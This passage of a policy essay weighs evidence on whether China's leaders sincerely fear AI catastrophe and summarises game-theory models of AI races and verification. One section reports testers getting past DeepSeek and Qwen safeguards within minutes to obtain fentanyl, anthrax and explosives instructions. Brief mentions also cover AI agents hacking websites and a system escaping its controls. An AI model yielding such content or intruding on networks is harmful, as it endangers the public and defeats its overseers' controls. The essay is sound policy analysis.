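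(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33 percent.

Now suppose Beijing instead halts a valuable training run in a way that outsiders can confirm. A sincere government would do this 50 percent of the time, and an insincere one 10 percent of the time. The chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 68 percent.

In the worked example, halting the training run would raise the value of a mutual limit from 45 points to about 64, while the speech would raise it only to about 46. The rates are invented, but the example shows that their ratio matters more than how dramatic the act is. The table adds a third act, which even a sincere government would usually refuse, and gives the estimate if Beijing doesn't act.

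| What Beijing might do | Rate if sincere | Rate if insincere | Estimate if it does | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a speech about AI risk | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Halt a valuable training run | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| Let foreign inspectors into its laboratories | 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |

Officials would learn more about Beijing's sincerity if Xi stopped talking about AI risk altogether than if he gave another speech about it. They would learn very little if Beijing refused inspectors, because it would probably do that whether or not it was sincere.

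Repetition doesn't help much either. Ten independent speeches would raise the estimate from 30 percent to about 58 percent. But a leader's speeches aren't independent, because a government that gave nine insincerely would give the tenth insincerely too.

### What Chinese leaders say

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure people always control it, according to Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper. Chinese diplomats at the United Nations have also urged caution with military AI, to avoid miscalculations and arms races, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

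Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about runaway AI, foreign hackers or chatbots that criticise the Party. Chen's warnings cover political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*. His concern about AI risks could therefore be sincere even if he mainly wants to keep AI under the Party's control.

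Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If so, they could fully believe Xi's statement in Shenzhen and still see no reason to slow down, because they expect ordinary regulation to keep people in charge.

Unofficial meetings between experts give a similar impression. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, which draws on first-hand experience of some of these meetings, reports that Chinese policymakers and industry people were mostly concerned with American chip restrictions, rules for registering models, content controls and copyright. The Americans wanted to discuss models that deceive people or escape their control. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States was racing ahead with so little regulation if it was really so worried. Americans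 can't learn what Xi thinks from these conversations, but the participants had less reason to perform for the public than a president at a summit.

### Frameworks, institutes and safety policies

In 2024, Chinese authorities published an AI safety framework that covered the risk of AI systems acting on their own and competing with people for control. Version 2.0, published in 2025, added principles for preventing AI from escaping human control. Officials are now writing rules that would leave users with the authority to decide what their AI agents do.

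An insincere government would also have reasons to publish such a framework. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, found one in an expert commentary published alongside version 2.0. The commentary said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. The drafters may still have been sincere, since an official frightened of AI might well tell colleagues that safety is good for exports to get the work approved.

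China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in 2025 as a network of existing research institutions. Joining it requires little of a university. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for dangerous abilities. Many Chinese companies have signed safety commitments, and CAICT, the state-backed testing institute, now tests for loss of control.

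These institutions are stronger evidence than speeches, because officials have to assign staff and money to them. They also give people inside the system a reason to keep raising the subject. But a safety policy becomes a costly signal only when it stops whoever adopted it from doing something they wanted to do. CAICT could send a stronger signal by naming the models that do badly in its tests, which would embarrass Chinese companies trying to win foreign customers.

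### What China has given up

There seems to be no public case in which Beijing delayed a release, refused to approve a model or accepted a foreign inspection because of catastrophic risk. Chinese laboratories have recently delayed major models, but for other reasons.

Zhipu (Z.ai) planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributes the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, and says the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

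Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train models on their processors, which is what a company does when it wants to go faster. Someone who saw only its release dates might mistake its pace for restraint. American controls have made such dates harder to interpret. If K4 comes out a year after K3, analysts will struggle to tell whether a safety review contributed to the delay, and Beijing could claim credit for a slowdown it didn't choose.

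China may also make a sacrifice for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Turning down good chips leaves China with less computing power. But Bessent attributes the decision to China's desire to build up its own chip industry, which it could want whether or not its leaders fear AI.

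Beijing could send a strong signal of sincerity by telling laboratories to stop publishing the weights of their most dangerous models. China has treated open-source technology as a key strategy since 2021, and Xi has promised to deepen open-source cooperation with the world, so Beijing would give up a lot by reversing course. But a government that had just decided to race for AGI would also stop publishing its best models. Outsiders could tell the two motives apart only if Beijing also showed them that it was slowing development or withholding the models from its own military.

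Inspection would be clearer evidence, but Beijing might refuse it for years even if it were sincere, because Chinese experts have objections unrelated to cheating. Some worry that joint tests would let American spies collect information on Chinese companies and government data. They would probably consider any proposal for inspectors to examine a model's weights and code unacceptable. Many also doubt that an American promise would survive a hostile Congress or the next president, and fear that a later administration could use whatever China had disclosed to accuse it of breaking the agreement.

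### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US chip controls. McGuire counts those complaints as evidence of bad faith, but even a government terrified of AI might have complained if it thought the United States was using the controls to hold it back.

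Beijing's choice to send diplomats rather than technical experts to Geneva is better evidence about its sincerity. Sending a few engineers would have been easy, and a worried government would have had technical questions for the Americans. Washington also passed up a chance to learn more a few months later, when it gathered AI safety institutes from around the world in San Francisco and didn't invite China.

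That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any sign of wanting to let AI make that decision, so they probably gave up little by agreeing.

The talks had lapsed by the time Trump took office, and his administration showed little interest in reviving them. Geopolitechs thinks that changed in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model alarmingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. Two weeks later, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry who would lead its side, and it had no information to give.

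Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. This showed that Xi was willing to talk, but talking about safety requires little commitment. The United States may benefit mostly from what it hears. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think such talks offer valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn about American weaknesses as well.

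Beijing then rejected a slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide. Two days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

This is some evidence that Beijing would refuse a limit, but it is weaker than it looks. Amodei runs a company and had nothing to offer China, and the same essay called for continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines to make them. Beijing would have turned that down whether or not it was sincere. The day before Guo spoke, Trump had also played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. As far as the public record shows, no American government has offered Beijing a slowdown on equal terms, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond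 to one.

Later that month, Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI during their regular economic and trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. Discussing AI alongside tariffs keeps it on the agenda of senior officials, including Bessent, whom the president listens to. It also makes it easier for Beijing to offer safety work in return for chips, as Sheehan warned.

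At the Washington summit on 24–26 September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". Only the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw some value in the new working groups.

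Neither statement's sentence on the channel defines "incident" or names who would answer a call. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Beijing could agree to a vague channel without giving anything up. But if a Chinese system caused an accident, hiding it would be damaging, and American officials would find out whether Beijing used the channel to admit it. An insincere government would be more likely to lie, as Moscow did about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk.

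The United States could face this test first. OpenAI's agents have already hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If they got into a Chinese network, Beijing would face the problem that worries Xiao and have to decide whether to believe an American official who said the intrusion was an accident.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As Sheehan argues, such exchanges reveal more than another statement of principle would.

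After the Shenzhen summit, however, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or which operations count as major.

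Keeping this promise could put China at a military disadvantage. An analyst at the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, and waiting for a person's approval takes time. But foreigners can't see whether a Chinese commander has thought about an AI's recommendation or just pressed a button. Since China could break the promise in secret, the promise is little evidence of Beijing's sincerity.

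Xi's warm welcome for Trump so soon after the new chip rule suggests that he values the relationship, though he had many reasons to value it besides AI, including tariffs and Taiwan.

As of early December, no public report indicated that the dialogue's promised November session had met or that the incident channel was working. Officials may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as that session, since Bessent had said the meeting there would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A missed session would be weak evidence about Beijing's sincerity, because Washington could also have caused the delay. But if the channel still has no named contacts by the summer of 2027, it will be hard to believe that either government considers it urgent.

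### Does Beijing want AGI?

Evidence about China's aims is better than evidence about its fears, because spending and plans are easier to observe. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will boost many industries and are not trying to achieve AGI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He points to the AI+ Initiative and to a 2017 national plan with similar aims.

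China's AI spending is consistent with this account. Alibaba, one of the country's biggest AI investors, plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. According to Chan, China has a programme like the Manhattan Project, but it is aimed at self-sufficiency in chips. China is also investing heavily in robots, a priority in its latest five-year plan.

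But Chan thinks China's approach partly results from having too few chips and too little capital. It is hard to tell a country that lacks the means to race for AGI from one that doesn't want to. If Chinese factories made enough chips, some of the present restraint could disappear without a change in Chinese leaders' goals. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about achieving AGI.

In August CNAS considered four interpretations of what is happening in China and concluded that the country's approach to AGI is a mixture. It thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding ambition it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This is compatible with Chan's testimony, but it suggests that the testimony may describe only the time when it was given. Mythos alarmed governments around the world between the testimony and CNAS's assessment, and Beijing may have started to take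 the most advanced systems more seriously.

If Chan is right, Beijing would give up less than Washington under a joint limit on AGI, because it isn't pursuing AGI very hard. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but China's signature would be weaker evidence of sincerity. Leaders who don't expect AGI soon also have little reason to worry about losing control of it. Evidence that China isn't racing therefore shouldn't count as evidence that it would make sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe.

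### Fentanyl recipes and weak enforcement

Colville thinks outsiders should pay less attention to Beijing's promises and more to how Chinese models behave. In late 2025 he reported that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had given China Media Project testers accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives. The testers got past the safeguards in about five minutes with a trick used on ChatGPT three years earlier. When they tried one of the prompts on OpenAI's models, the company closed their accounts.

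DeepSeek's own technical papers similarly show that people could trick its model into breaking its rules up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said it had dealt with this by adding a risk control system to its service, but Colville's team ran its tests on the company's website, where the system was presumably on.

Colville also looks at what the leadership has said to its own officials. The State Council's 2017 plan listed a stronger international position as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. A year later Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition. Colville suspects that Beijing wants to look responsible because doing so helps spread Chinese technology and influence, and he expects it to put national strategy ahead of safety whenever the two conflict.

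These are serious points, and the test results are harder to dismiss than the quotations, because a model that gives instructions for growing anthrax is dangerous whatever its makers believe. Any government might have told its officials in 2017 that a new technology would bring prestige, and Beijing could have become more worried since.

Poor safeguards could still mean that Beijing cannot enforce its rules, even if Xi is entirely sincere. Colville himself describes how provincial governments ignored environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, and how local officials neglected basic safety during the zero-Covid campaign. Provinces now have to help meet a national target of 70 percent AI adoption within two years. An official who may lose a promotion for missing that target has little reason to hold up a local company over a safety test.

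One difficulty with this reply is that Chinese companies follow other rules well enough. The China Media Project has repeatedly found that their models suppress politically sensitive speech, so laboratories can apparently restrict what a chatbot says when regulators insist. Similarly, Chinese air pollution fell sharply once Beijing made reducing it a priority after 2013. But censors have had decades of practice with forbidden political topics, and blocking a known topic may be easier than recognising a dangerous request disguised as a bedtime story.

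Analysts could partly settle this by repeating the tests, which are now about a year old. Anyone with an internet connection could try the same tricks on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.4. If laboratories have fixed the weaknesses that outsiders reported, they probably lacked skill or staff before. If a well-publicized trick still works a year later, indifference becomes a more likely explanation.

The two explanations have the same immediate result for a president considering a limit, because China would break it in either case, but they call for different responses. American experts could help a sincere but disorganised government by sharing testing methods, as Sheehan proposes, but they couldn't do much for a government that didn't want to know.

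### Whose sincerity?

"Beijing" refers to people who may disagree with each other. Xi might fear losing control of AI more than his ministers do, or he might be repeating what a worried adviser wrote for him. The Ministry of State Security has to protect the Party. The foreign ministry wants support from developing countries, and it may hesitate over a limit negotiated only with Washington because China presents itself as their champion at the United Nations.

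Chinese scientists are probably the easiest to believe. Some, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, regularly discuss AI safety with foreigners. Colville accepts that some scientists may be sincere but points out that they may be unable to change government policy. American experts who spend their time with the most concerned people in China could easily overestimate how concerned its leaders are.

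Companies have their own interests. Moonshot wants more computing power now, whatever its founders think about the long-term risks. A laboratory might also be more careful than its government requires, for example because it would lose foreign customers after a serious accident.

Which of these people matter depends on what the United States wants from China. An incident channel would work only if the official on duty at night had permission to admit a mistake. Better safeguards on published models depend mostly on companies and the regulators who supervise them. A limit on large training runs would depend on Xi and on whether the army and provincial governments obeyed him.

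A single probability for Beijing's sincerity would hide these differences. It would be more useful for an intelligence agency to estimate separately whether China would report an accident honestly, stop a dangerous release, and keep to a training limit after falling behind. Past behaviour could soon give analysts some evidence on the first two, but they may have no comparable behaviour to study for the third until a limit exists.

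## Whether better information makes the rivalry safer

The president in the worked example could never expect to lose by learning a fact, because he could always ignore it and make the same choice. He loses that protection when a rival reacts to the same fact. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each plan six months of safety tests, and neither knows which is ahead. Both then learn that they are two weeks apart. Each expects the other to skip some tests, so each skips some of its own. Accurate news has made both countries less safe, and the president can't avoid the danger by ignoring the news, because Beijing will still act on it.

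Mathematical models of such races give different results on whether information helps, mainly because in some models each side chooses only once, while in others the two sides can watch each other and respond.

### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.6, its AI has a 60 percent chance of working and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

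A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is its enmity towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the gap between them and s the leader's safety. To win, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

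(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader in the second case chose a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower's payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.35 if it lost.

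The gap is a difference in capability. Enmity is closer to an intention, because it depends on what a team thinks its rival would do with a victory and on how much it fears a disaster. Both affect the outcome, and halving the enmity makes the leader as safe as doubling the gap would.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States leads, the care its laboratories can take therefore depends on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be compared with a catastrophe. If those leaders sincerely feared a catastrophe, their enmity would be lower and American laboratories could be more careful.

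They could do so only if Washington knew about that fear. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and China's enmity is 0.5, but American officials think it is 1. They choose a safety level of 0.3 when they could have chosen 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent instead of 40. If China's enmity is 1 and they think it is 0.5, they choose 0.6, and China wins with a safety level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then slightly over 70 percent, about the same as if they had been right. In this example, better intelligence about Beijing's intentions makes the world safer if it corrects an excessive fear of China, but otherwise it mostly affects who wins.

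### How much the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

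| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning without taking risks, so it has less reason to take them. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble, and one that learns its rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

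Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result by saying that danger rises the more teams know, but they acknowledge that the third row is an exception. When enmity is moderate and skill doesn't matter much, the race is safer if everyone knows everyone's capability than if each team knows only its own. If each team knows only its own, the winner is reckless only when it is weak, which means both teams are weak. That happens often when µ is low but rarely when it is high. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner is reckless when the teams are close in capability. As µ rises, two close teams become less rare than two weak ones.

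In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own capabilities, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That degree of ignorance is no longer a realistic option, since two governments published tests of Kimi K3 a week after its release. Washington can now choose only how much to add to what both countries already know.

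### When openness calms a race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, a state that leads by some amount after subtracting safety wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and 99 percent if m is 50.

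Revealing both states' capabilities has two opposing effects. If the states discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard can't gain much by cutting safety and the leader doesn't need to. If they discover they are close, both cut safety sharply to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, the race is safer when both states know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

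In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous option when m rises above 6. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 65 percent chance of winning. But the difference in risk between the options can be small. If the state with the higher score always won, both options in this example would carry a risk of about 49 percent.

They also suggest that races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942, American scientists could forecast the remaining work much better. The government spent heavily on the project, and secrecy replaced open publication.

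AI may be going the same way, because laboratories now know that more compute and data usually produce better models. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, whereas Toner reports that the heads of leading American companies expect AGI within two to five years. But a race can be close to its end without being decisive. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in two months, which suggests that a small lead in today's models does little to determine who wins. A lead might matter far more if AI systems took over AI research. Nobody has measured m for AI, so Washington can't use the formula to decide what to reveal.

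### Sputnik, South Africa and the missile race

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, revived its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals didn't race to match it. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, many states that know they are far behind choose peaceful nuclear technology over a race they would lose.

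Their fourth case is the missile gap. They argue that Washington took a risky course because it believed it was behind, and that Moscow might have prevented the race by credibly revealing what it had. Khrushchev instead boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American leaders learned the truth in 1961, when they had 40 missiles and Moscow had four, yet by 1965 they had built more than 1,000. Accurate information didn't stop the build-up, at least once it was under way.

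The race for the atomic bomb is a better example of information that might have helped. Albert Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt about such a weapon, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, according to whom the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

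These cases show how the two effects could work, but four chosen examples can't show which effect is more common.

### Laggards that gamble

In the models discussed so far, a wider gap between leader and laggard makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states will use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. It finds that the effect of a wider gap depends on how hostile and capable the laggard is.

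A wide gap is safer if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, because the laggard then doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard neglects safety because taking that risk is its best hope of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

This matters for McGuire's plan to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If China gives up when it is that far behind, the plan makes both countries safer. If China is still close enough to win by taking risks, and its leaders think an American victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, the plan could encourage the recklessness that McGuire wants time to avoid. To predict which will happen, a president would need to know how Chinese leaders regard defeat, as well as how many months behind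 they are.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety improvements can backfire, as American officials feared with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. If rivals are avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, a partial fix may lead them to use it.

### Watching each other and responding

Two papers from 2026 model rivals that respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of that maximum. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

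They ask when the companies will pace themselves, meaning slow down so that AI doesn't advance faster than safety. Each company's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If the rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't keep up a joint slowdown. Between that level and (1 − g)α, they could end up either pacing or racing. Above (1 − g)α, pacing can still last, but always racing is no longer a stable strategy.

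In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, the cut-offs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a company gives up less by waiting for it.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that companies can hide a new model for some time before releasing it. A company that cheats on a slowdown gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival can react. If it hides its work for six months and g is one-half, it gains three months of full-speed progress. When the danger is in the middle range and racing never becomes too dangerous to serve as a threat, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. Companies could therefore gain by letting outside evaluators inspect their internal models and report what they find.

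In some of the earlier models, revealing capabilities increases the danger because teams choose only once and can use news about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies use the same kind of news to catch and punish cheating, which gives both a reason to hold back. Openness makes restraint possible, but both companies can still end up racing however quickly each learns what the other is doing. If the danger is low enough, no amount of openness will keep them from racing.

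Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), combines openness with trust. In its model, a company that stops can't restart, and its rival notices after a delay. Each company also suspects that the other might be a type that will never stop. If trust is low, both race until a disaster happens. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster.

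At that middle level of trust, faster monitoring can make the rivalry more dangerous before it makes it safer. If each company can soon confirm that the other has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it has that confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops. Monitoring has to become even faster before either company can safely stop first.

For example, if American agencies could detect a Chinese halt within six months instead of two years, both governments might decide to wait and see. If detection took only a few days, one of them might be persuaded to halt first. These delays are illustrative, because the paper doesn't estimate them for any country. But the result is a reason not to assume that every improvement in verification makes restraint more likely.

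In this model, trust is a belief about whether the rival would ever stop, so it is about intentions. Two governments with equally good satellites and similar AI could either race or stop, depending on what each believed about the other.

### When pausing is in a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, return to a model with a single choice, but they allow for states to believe that losing control of AI would be worse than losing the race. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for both states, where C can be more than 1.

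The table shows the results of their formulas if a safe loss is worth nothing and small differences in capability matter a lot. In the last column, the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both states paused.

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Evenly matched states | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
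| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

When the states are evenly matched, C has to be at least 1.6 before a joint pause can last, and almost 9 before each state would pause whatever the other did. Between those values, each state wants to pause only if it expects the other to do so.

A president who knew only that China was clearly behind couldn't tell which row of the last column applied. If he knew only that Chinese leaders put the harm of a catastrophe at 5, he couldn't tell whether a pause would need their trust. He would need both facts, though the size of the gap would matter less if both states thought the harm of a catastrophe was no greater than the value of a victory.

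Roussel and colleagues assume that C is the same for both states and that both know it, so they can't say what would happen if Washington misjudged how much Beijing feared AI. They also assume that both states know the gap, though they suspect that more uncertainty about it would make a pause easier. Their paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

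### One prize, two rational states and a known risk

In several of these models, the race ends when someone wins the single prize. Real companies release a new model every few months, and a company that falls behind can often copy the winner. If coming second is not much worse than winning, enmity is lower and the danger is smaller. But a loser who keeps going can also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, they find that the race becomes more dangerous, because each state benefits less from its own caution.

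The models with two states also treat each country as one rational player. But American companies race one another as well as China, and a president may worry more about the next election than the next decade. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, µ is 2 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with five teams and 42 percent with two. If an American company's nearest rival is also American, news that China is far behind won't give the company much more room to be careful.

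The least realistic assumption is that everyone knows how dangerous racing is. Roussel and colleagues base their figure of 15 percent on surveys in which researchers disagreed widely. In one, 38 to 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If Chinese officials think the risk is 1 percent and American officials think it is 30 percent, the two governments will expect different payoffs from the same choices.

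Governments could learn more about that risk together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is how bad a team considers losing the race, relative to a disaster. Convincing evidence that a disaster would be worse than people thought therefore lowers everyone's enmity, while evidence about the size of the gap does not. Washington might gain more by showing Beijing how an American system escaped its controls than by showing it how capable that system was.

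The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for forecasting. None of these papers fits its equations to data on AI companies or governments, and the percentages depend on scales that nobody knows how to apply to real laboratories.

### Secret, shared or published

None of these papers analyzes what happens when one government secretly discovers the other's capabilities. But if Beijing doesn't know what Washington has learned, it can't react to it, so the president is again in the position of a single decision-maker and shouldn't expect the information to leave him worse off by his own standards. He could still increase the danger to everyone, for instance by cutting tests after learning that China was two weeks behind. Beijing might then notice that American laboratories had sped up and guess why.

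Whether to share a finding with Beijing depends on the finding. News that China is close is the riskiest kind to share if the race is decisive. News of a long American lead could calm a rival that has little hope of catching up, but it could push a hostile and capable one to gamble. Chinese officials might also doubt such news, since Washington would want them to think they were far behind whether or not it was true.

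Washington could also share technology as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes enforce itself, without either side relying on the other's good faith. American officials would still need to know how far ahead the leader is, because whether the pact can prevent a race depends on that.

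Promising to share the benefits of AI could reduce enmity directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Companies agree in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose they pledge half, and consider money going to those causes 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and with a gap of 0.3 the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48. Companies that sign before anyone knows who is ahead rarely want to withdraw after finding out. Governments might be less likely to keep the promise, since no court could make the winner pay.

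Publication, unlike a private message to Beijing, would reach every laboratory, including American ones, and members of Congress who want a faster race. Officials couldn't take the information back if it had the wrong effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep their knowledge private otherwise, but they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

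Test results for models that anyone can download are already public, so Washington has mostly lost the choice of whether to disclose what those models can do. It can still choose whether to publish what it learns from spies about unreleased models, hidden data centres and Chinese leaders' beliefs, but publishing any of this could expose the source.

The case for sharing intelligence is strongest when it shows that a country is keeping to a limit. If American agencies confirmed that China had halted its large training runs but kept this secret to protect a source, Chinese leaders wouldn't know that Washington had seen them stop. They might then expect the Americans to keep racing, and resume their own training runs. Inspectors who report to both governments would avoid this problem, because each would know what the other had been told.
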